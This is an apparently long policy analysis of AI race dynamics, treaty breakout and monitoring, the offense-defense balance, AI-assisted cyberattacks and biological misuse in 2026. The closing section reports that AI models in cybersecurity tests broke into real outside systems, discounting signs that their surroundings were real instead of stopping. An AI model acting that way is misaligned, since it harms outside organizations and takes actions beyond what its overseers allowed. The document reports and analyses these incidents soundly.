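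*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their remedy. Their model also gives no reason to avoid acting alone when the action is good, since having more people able to act then makes it more likely that someone will. Supporters of open weights think publication is usually good, and the model can't settle whether they are right. It does show that a harmful release becomes more likely as more developers have something harmful to release, even if all of them mean well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe.

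### A race between safety and speed

So far each developer's risk has been fixed, but competition could change how much risk developers are willing to take. The best-known model of this, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

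Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The other teams get 1 − e if the winner succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill matters much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

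s = μ/(en)

with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety that each one chooses.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 1.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
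|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams never makes the race safer in the first and last of the three information columns. In the middle column, where teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two if skill matters enough. This is because the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But with ten teams and μ = 10, the risk goes back up to 9%.

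The last column is the most relevant to convergence. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. The leader's safety falls to zero as its lead disappears, so a developer barely ahead of its rivals takes more risk than one well ahead.

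This is a serious argument against convergence, but it depends on the model's assumption that the first team to finish takes the whole prize and ends the race. A ceiling that everyone obeyed would put that prize out of reach, so the model better describes a race to break through the ceiling or to find methods that get much more out of the permitted compute. The model may also understate the danger of having many developers, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster.

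### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states again trade safety for performance, but a state with performance k beats a rival with performance j with probability

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mj))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant and m is how decisive the race is. If one state is ahead by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 62% when m is 5 and 88% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

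More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Letting each state know how capable the other is can reduce or increase the danger. If the two learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to gamble, but if they learn that they are close, both may cut safety to get ahead. In the version Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

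Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had four, so accurate information might have prevented the rush. In the space race, information sped up the competition. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that a rival was just ahead of them, and they hurried to launch a satellite. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

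Inspections under a compute ceiling would show rivals roughly how close they were. This would be reassuring if a small lead rarely decided the race, but could encourage corner-cutting if it usually did. Emery-Xu and colleagues also model the case where the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, which is closer to a world with many active developers. Each state then benefits less from its own caution. With no information about capabilities and an enmity of 0.9, both states choose just over half as much safety when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's as they do when only the winner's count.

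Other models make the case against parity less clear. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind holds off deploying until it has caught up, so closing the gap adds risk. But a larger gap is more dangerous between bitter enemies, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of the model. An experiment with human players also suggests that a gap can add risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds without knowing when the game would end, and falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice.

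A moderate gap may also make it easier to reach a deal. *The IAEA Solution* considers a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards for being ahead are high, the bargain prevents a race only within a limited range of gaps. An absolute ceiling might narrow the gap between two countries into that range and then below it, where the leader has less to offer because its rival has caught up.

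### How much competition adds to the risk

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Texas A&M University economist Li Gan tries to separate the effect of competition from the effect of having more developers. Gan models companies during a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to put into capability research. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but a company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

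In the main version, the companies split a fixed amount of danger between them, so adding a company does not add danger unless it makes the others hurry. Let V be how much one more month of delay by every company would reduce the total hazard. If only one of N companies delays, the hazard falls by just V/N. That company also loses r because its rewards arrive later, and k(N − 1)π/N because its odds of winning get worse. Here k is how strongly the prize depends on speed, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The company therefore accepts the delay only if

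V ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)π

With three companies, r = 0.25% a month, k = 7.5% a month and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.3% a month. If a rule slowed all three together, no company's odds of winning would change, and V would only have to exceed r, which is 0.25% a month.

| Companies | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
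| 3, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the differences between the rows are results. Most of the increase comes from the third company. By the fourth, the companies are already putting everything they can into capability research. Since at least four companies were close together in late 2026, a ceiling that brought in more would add little to this kind of pressure. Additional companies could still add risk if each carries a fixed amount of danger of its own. In that case, companies may do less research as more of them join, but in Gan's calculations total risk still rises from one company to five.

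One of Gan's results supports convergence. If every company published its findings immediately, all would stay level and none would gain by hurrying, so they would slow to the pace they would choose together. But a company that published late or kept some research private would get a head start, and some of the incentive to race would return. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings too.

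Competition doesn't always make companies race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that share the risk of a disaster that would end both businesses. They can keep racing forever when the danger is low, but racing no longer makes sense for either firm once the danger is high enough. Firms that underestimate the danger would presumably behave as if it were low.

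### How long a follower takes to catch a paused leader

A second paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), models breakout from an agreement in which two countries pause capability research but continue safety research and keep building data centers. One of them might then advance in secret. The agreement freezes the gap between the two countries, whereas an absolute compute ceiling lets the follower close it. But the model can still show how the temptation to cheat depends on the size of the gap.

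The follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion, which means learning from the leader's published work, products and leaks, closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month. If the leader has stopped and the gap is *G*, the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* each month, so diffusion contributes less as the follower gets closer.

Let G₀ be the gap when the leader stops. The solution is easier to see if one adds a/d to the gap, because the sum shrinks at the constant rate d:

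G(t) + a/d = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt)

The follower catches up when G(t) is zero. Dividing both sides by a/d then gives e^(dt) = 1 + dG₀/a. If u stands for dG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / d

While the leader was still moving, a follower that kept pace with it advanced by a + dG₀ per month, so it was G₀/(a + dG₀) months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower takes (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times that long to catch up. This factor is close to 1 if the follower does nearly all of its research itself, and it grows as the follower depends more on the leader.

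For example, suppose the follower is six months behind and u is 3.9, so that diffusion provides 80% of its progress. The factor is then 2, and catching up takes 12 months. Gan worked backwards, taking the six months and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculating how much diffusion they imply. The model therefore shows what would have to be true for China to need about a year to catch a halted United States, but doesn't confirm that estimate. For catching up to take 12 months, diffusion would have to provide 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight.

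In the full version of the model, research speeds up as AI improves and computing power grows. Diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Halving the diffusion rate, perhaps through better secrecy, would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 15.

### When two countries would keep an agreement

A country that cheats wants to get ahead before the other one can respond. Gan gives each country four possible outcomes.

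| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| B: it breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| C: both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| R: both race | 1.0 |
| W: it keeps waiting while the other breaks out | 0.6 |

These values assume that surviving is worth 1 to each country and that control over the future is worth another 4, which the two expect to share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. C, for example, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

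Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Suppose instead that they pay for inspections that would discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month. The other country has a response window of w months, so the chance that inspectors miss the program for that long is e^(−mw). If they find it in time, the other country restarts its own research, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 as well. Cheating doesn't pay if

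e^(−mw) × B + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C

Rearranging this gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383 / w

A shorter window requires more monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will join unless it still does better than in a race. This is the participation condition:

m ≤ (C − R)/27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, so the window w must be at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If rivals could catch up or pull decisively ahead in less time than that, enough monitoring to deter them would cost more than the agreement is worth.

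With a 12-month window, the least monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32% chance of finding a secret program in time. This is enough to deter a country because a 32% chance of losing the agreement's benefits just offsets a 68% chance of gaining the larger reward from a breakout. If the country cheats anyway, because it misjudges the odds or values control more than expected, it will probably succeed. To cut the chance of success to 5%, the countries would need about eight times as much monitoring, which would cost more than four times what either gains from cooperating.

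### Why the agreement has a clock

The response window shrinks during the pause even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. In Gan's baseline, computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A country that starts cheating later has more chips and catches up faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed to deter it (findings a month) | Will both countries pay for it? |
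|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | No |

The catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last date at which the countries would agree to continue. Gan compares this with the AI Futures Project's proposal that the United States and China pause for five years.

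How long cooperation could last is sensitive to what the countries can control. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last to month 31.8, but if monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation could not start. Cooperation would last only to month 10.9 if a country needed two months to restart its research after an alarm, or if computing power doubled every three months. If the agreement also committed the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation could last to month 25.5, because it would be safer and therefore worth more to both countries.

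These results suggest that a compute ceiling needs to cover how many chips countries have as well as how they use them. A ceiling on training runs alone lets the stock of chips grow, and each new data center shortens the time rivals have to respond to a violation.

### When the rivals are more alike

Convergence can mean that a follower catches up in computing power, in its AI models, or in both, and these have different effects in the mathematical model. The table uses the baseline monitoring cost throughout.

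| Follower | Response window at the start | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Six months behind, 81% of progress from diffusion (baseline) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Six months behind, 41% of progress from diffusion | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Six months behind, with the leader's computing power and no diffusion | 4.4 months | Never starts |
| Fully equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 months | Never starts |
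| Fully equal, and a 9-month lead is decisive | 9.0 months | 5.7 |
| Fully equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 months | 12.4 |
| Fully equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 months | 22.8 |

A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in less than six months, because the leader had fewer chips when it did the same work. In the baseline, the two never start cooperating. They could if monitoring cost half as much, because the critical window would then be 3.45 months.

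Between full equals, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts, so catching up no longer means anything. What matters is how far ahead it must get before the other country can't recover. Gan measures a decisive lead by how far a country advancing at full speed would get in Δ months from the start of the pause. After t months of pause, a cheater can cover the same distance in

12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) / 2^(t/12)] months

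If Δ is 12, the window is 12 months at the start. A year later it is 12 × log₂(1.5), or about 7 months, barely longer than the critical window.

Two equal countries could therefore keep an agreement for longer than the unequal pair in the baseline, but only if a decisive lead took more than about 15.5 months of full-speed progress. If six months were enough, they could not start an agreement. The central disagreement about rough parity is over how large a lead would be decisive, which nobody knows. The necessary lead would be small if being a few months ahead let a country disable its rival's data centers, and large if armed forces were slow to make use of better AI.

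Gan also reports a result in favor of equality between the countries. The baseline assumes that each country expects half of the control over the future if they race. A country with a head start would probably expect more. The follower then gains less from cooperating and has more reason to gamble on a breakout.

| Follower's expected share of control | Critical window | Last month of cooperation |
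|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11.2 months | 2.9 |
| 45% | 8.9 months | 10.8 |
| 50% | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 55% | 5.4 months | 25.7 |

If convergence raises the follower's expected share, it reduces the temptation to cheat but shortens the window. Gan varies the two separately and doesn't say which effect is larger, but the tables allow a rough comparison. A follower that is six months behind and expects 40% of the control would keep an agreement only to month 2.9. Two equal countries, each expecting half, would keep one to month 12.4 if a 12-month lead were decisive. On those assumptions, convergence would make an agreement last longer. Equality looks worse in the baseline partly because the baseline gives a follower that is well behind the same expected share as the leader.

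### How far to trust the numbers

Gan offers the dates as illustrations and has no evidence for how much countries value survival or control. Other reasonable inputs give very different results. For instance, the model's simulation of the takeoff puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if both countries race. If governments believed that, they would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so their threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, after some safety research had made a race less deadly.

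The definition of a successful breakout also favors the cheater, because in the baseline a follower succeeds when it passes the frozen leader. Even if the leader waited out the full 36-month pause before restarting, it would still be the first to reach the end of the takeoff, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore matters only if the follower can do something irreversible while it leads.

The estimated risk of accidents depends on whether the first country to finish the takeoff can make everyone safe. If it can, a mutual pause of 24 months leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the other country's systems stay dangerous until that country finishes too, the chance is 79%. With dozens of developers near a compute ceiling, it seems less likely that one developer's success would end the danger from all the others.

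A rule that binds only the leader could backfire. Gan tests a limit on the monthly risk that the leader may take. The limit lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But if a follower keeps racing, the combined chance rises from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down late in the takeoff and the follower catches up when both have their most dangerous systems.

Gan's agreement has only two parties, and it is unclear how the results would extend to more. Suppose twelve developers each had to monitor the other eleven separately, with the cost per rival and the gain from cooperating unchanged. The most each would pay to monitor any one rival would fall to an eleventh, so the critical window would grow from 6.89 months to more than six years. A shared inspectorate could avoid most of that cost, but the developers would have to trust it to report every violation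 to all of them at once.

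## Misuse, accidents and the balance between attack and defense

The danger of having many developers near a compute ceiling depends partly on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and that may differ between software and disease.

### The security dilemma

Many of the things a country does to make itself safer make other countries less safe, so countries that only want to be safe can still end up threatening each other. This is called the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) contrasts it with ordinary life, where putting bars on the windows alarms only burglars. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut Germany off from its colonies and trade, whatever the British intended.

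Jervis thinks the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether a country can tell a rival's preparations for attack from preparations for defense.

The offense-defense balance affects arms races by changing how much a country must spend to offset a rival's new weapons. Suppose offsetting each dollar costs 50 cents. If country A spends an extra $8 billion, country B restores its security with $4 billion, A responds with $2 billion, and spending tapers off at a total of about $16 billion. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50 instead, the same $8 billion leads to responses of $12 billion, then $18 billion, then $27 billion. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a country that expects to win by striking first and lose by waiting may attack even if it would prefer peace.

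Jervis combines the two questions into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations for attack and defense look the same | Most dangerous: peaceful countries have to behave like aggressors | Countries threaten each other somewhat, but all can usually be secure |
| Preparations look different | Countries can arm without threatening others and get warning of an attack, but aggression may succeed | Safest |

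Jervis argues that nuclear deterrence has the same effect as a strong defense, because both sides can have it at once and neither gains by striking first.

AI for cybersecurity belongs in the top row. A model that can find software flaws is equally useful to people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. Under a compute ceiling, a training run above the limit would be a visible sign that a developer might be seeking an advantage. But below the limit, a data center full of models searching for flaws would look the same whether its owner was planning an attack or protecting its own software.

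A country's vulnerability also affects how long it can wait before responding to a possible threat. Jervis observes that countries able to survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement do not have to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. If a breakout would leave rivals weaker but still able to recover, they can wait for inspectors to confirm it, but if they might never recover, a false alarm could start a conflict.

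Governments can be badly wrong about the balance between attack and defense. Before 1914 most European leaders thought attackers would win quickly, so they kept large armies and hurried to mobilize. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than the enemy's territory. Something similar could happen with AI, because a government that overestimates what a rival's model can do has the same reasons to strike first as it would if the model were that capable.

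### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides invest more in a technology, attackers often benefit at first and defenders later. A wall along half a border is of little use because an invader can go around it, but doubling its length can close the gap. Germany took advantage of such a gap in 1940, when France's fortifications did not cover the Belgian border.

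Their model of software flaws works in the same way. Suppose a system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds D and fixes them. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is

A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither finds more than N. These unknown flaws, called zero days, are valuable to attackers because no fix exists yet. In the table, the system has ten flaws and both sides always make the same effort. The last two columns extend the model to defenders who fix only some of what they find.

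| Flaws each side finds | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 90% | If they fix 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.6 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and gets nothing once both find them all. This is the hopeful case for powerful AI, because good enough tools could let defenders remove nearly every flaw. But if defenders fix only a fraction f of what they find, the attacker does best when each side finds N/(2f) flaws, where N is the total number of flaws. When f is below one half, N/(2f) is larger than N, so better tools keep helping attackers until both sides find every flaw.

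The 14% in the last column comes from Futurum Group's *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, which relays figures from Anthropic. Developers had patched only 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and a serious flaw typically took about two weeks to fix. The percentage would rise as they worked through the backlog, so 14% is too low an estimate for the long run. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the Linux project alone had patched over a thousand flaws in a month.

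Publishing a fix also protects only the people who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument to organizations that lag behind in security. A large bank might benefit when both attackers and defenders have better AI, while a small clinic running old software remains at the stage where more investment mostly helps the attacker.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear while attackers and defenders are searching, but companies release new software constantly. Defenders benefit in the long run only if they remove flaws faster than programmers add them. They also assume that the attacker and the defender find different flaws by chance. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws for both, defenders do better, because they will already have fixed much of what an attacker finds.

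That last point slightly favors convergence. If followers reach the ceiling by copying the leader, their models may all find the same flaws, so a defender with one good model would be protected against attackers using the others.

On the other hand, defenders would lose much of their head start, which in 2026 was the roughly five months it took dangerous cyber skills to reach an open-weight model. An effective ceiling might make up for this by slowing the arrival of new skills, but only if better methods did not keep producing them.

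No single feature of cyberspace determines whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many features that favor each side. Attackers need only one success, and they choose the target and the time. Defenders are more numerous, have the law on their side, and can make an attacker get through several layers of protection. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that AI's net effect is "not predetermined" and that decisions about developing and deploying AI can change it. One such decision is to give defenders early access to a model, which is easiest when few developers have a model that capable.

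### One easy and destructive technology

An advantage for defense in most areas would not help if a single technology let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or confiscated every piece of glass. Even if nearly everyone had behaved well, a few people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

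Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The risk of misuse depends more on how many of these people have access to a model than on what most people want. If one person in a million would use a model for mass murder given the chance, then on average twelve companies with 1,000 trusted employees each would have 0.012 such people among their staff, while ten million users of an open model would include ten. Companies can also screen and supervise employees, but nobody screens the people who download an open model.

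The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as this kind of threat. In one of Bostrom's examples, five people with some skill need a year to build a small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If such a group could instead release a disease that killed billions, civilization would probably last no more than a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

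Bostrom distinguishes this threat from that of a few powerful actors with strong incentives to do harm. If nuclear submarines had been easy to find, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have had a reason to strike first. Jervis's two questions are mostly about that second kind of threat. A balance of power between governments might solve it without reducing the danger from a destructive technology that ten million people can use.

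Bostrom warns that such a technology could be discovered, but leaves open whether one exists. The remedies are also drastic: much more effective policing of individuals, stronger global government, or both. The economist Robin Hanson objects, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on his blog Overcoming Bias, that anyone looking for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. A global authority strong enough to prevent every misuse of AI would itself threaten the rough parity that supporters of convergence want.

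### Who can be deterred

Deterrence needs someone to punish. If an attacker would gain G and expects a punishment of C with probability q, the attack does not pay when

q × C > G

To deter an attack, the punishment has to be more than twice the attacker's gain if victims identify and punish the attacker half the time, and more than 100 times the gain if they succeed only 1% of the time. An attacker who wants to die may not care about any punishment. An anonymous criminal is harder to find than a government and has much less to lose, since governments have territory, trade and armed forces that others can threaten.

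States still carry out many cyberattacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. So having something to lose does not stop governments from hacking. Deterrence probably limits how much damage they do more than how often they attack, because they can expect a weak response to theft or minor disruption. The 75% covers only infrastructure incidents that the agency handled, so it does not mean that states are behind most cybercrime.

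AI companies fall somewhere between governments and criminals in how easily they can be deterred. They have offices, money and managers, so they have a lot to lose and courts can punish them for negligence. But the threat of punishment will not prevent a failure that managers do not foresee, and once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot control what strangers do with them.

### The 2026 record on cyberattacks

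The best evidence about what happens when capable AI spreads comes from cyberattacks in late 2026. On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency mainly blamed easily available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI services. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness. In the same statement, the agency said it believed good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

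Much of the attention has gone to ARTEX, a program that uses a language model to carry out several stages of a break-in. Its developer published it in July 2026 as a tool for security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission. It is a clear case of Jervis's top row, because testers and thieves can use the same program. The FBI warned in an alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack many targets at once. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions.

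The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but others kept distributing copies and modified versions. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count does not measure the number of attackers. Their continued spread shows that a developer can do little to contain a program once it is public, and the same is true of model weights.

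Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. The figures count reports, and a single break-in at a shared supplier can lead to many reports.

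On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the FBI named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests. The American cybersecurity agency CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, a word that could cover a wide range.

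None of these reports measures how many attacks would have happened without AI. People look harder for AI once officials warn about it, and an attacker who would have used older tools may have switched to AI. Still, agencies in several countries noticed an increase within about three months of each other, so better detection is unlikely to explain all of it.

In early November Britain's NCSC had not seen a rise in exploitation to match the rise in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later it reported more attacks, but through familiar weaknesses. Attackers seem to have used AI mainly to exploit flaws that people had neglected to fix. This fits an earlier NCSC forecast that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security updates. It also fits the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but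 won't change what they want.

This offers some reassurance if many developers end up just below a compute ceiling. Cheap and widely available models have so far led to more crime of a familiar kind, and well-run organizations can stop most of it. But stopping nearly all attacks is not enough if attacks become much more numerous. If good practice stops 99% of attacks and the number of attacks rises a hundredfold, as many succeed as would have succeeded before the rise with no protection. Many organizations also do not follow good practice. NCSC itself sounds more concerned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organization.

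### Biological misuse

Biology is harder to judge because there is no similar record of attacks and researchers cannot safely test real ones, so they use indirect studies. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) is a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Specialists answered questions in their own fields, and OpenAI's o3 scored higher than 94% of them.

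Knowing the answer to a biology question does not make someone able to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of laboratory tasks over several weeks. Few in either group completed the main series, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, although the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks.

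The two results are compatible. A model can know more than most experts and still be of limited use to a beginner who lacks manual skill and doesn't know which questions to ask. If so, the people to worry about are those with some training, who are far fewer than a model's users. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and even a small increase in the number of people able to make a weapon that could kill millions would matter.

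In biology, defenders may never reach the point where more investment favors them. Defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model win by covering every weak point. A software company can send one fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but protecting people against a new disease requires developing a vaccine or treatment, manufacturing it and getting it to each person. Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, so extending their optimistic result for software to biology would require a separate argument.

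### Whether open weights favor defenders

The same disagreement came up in July 2026, as American officials considered restrictions on Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the dispute to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model that came close to the American frontier at much lower cost. Microsoft published an open letter against such restrictions, dated July 24, which 235 companies had signed by the time Willison described it. Google and OpenAI stayed out at first but later signed.

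The letter argues that a broad community can find and fix weaknesses, and also warns that closed models could fail in ways outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic did not sign. In its reply, the company agreed that open models are good for competition and customers, and denied ever wanting to ban them. But it doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Developers cannot monitor how people use an open model, reliably keep safeguards on it, or take it back. Anthropic gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. The company wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to settle such questions.

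Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models and still signed the letter, so commercial interest doesn't fully predict which side a company took.

The letter is most convincing about software, where defenders can easily copy a fix and many are too small to get special access to a closed model. Even there, the older debate over whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders is inconclusive, according to Garfinkel and Dafoe. Anthropic is more convincing about biology, because there is no easy fix to distribute.

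The cyberattacks of 2026 do not settle the debate over open models. The NCSC blamed cheap open models, which supports Anthropic's worry, but it also blamed illegally resold access to AI services, which let attackers use models whose weights were secret. Nobody has counted the attacks that defenders prevented with open models. A middle course is to give selected defenders a more capable version of a model. According to Futurum Group, OpenAI expanded such a program in August 2026, and its specialized model completed about 95% of a set of advanced security tasks, compared with about 2% for standard models.

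Convergence would make that middle course harder to maintain, because selective access works only if every developer with a comparable model restricts it.

### Accidents during testing

In 2026 AI models also broke into real organizations without anyone intending it. OpenAI was the first to disclose such a break-in, in July. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported a similar incident at Meta in August, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

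*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes tests in which the instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. People had failed to seal off the test, and the models also failed to stop when they should have.

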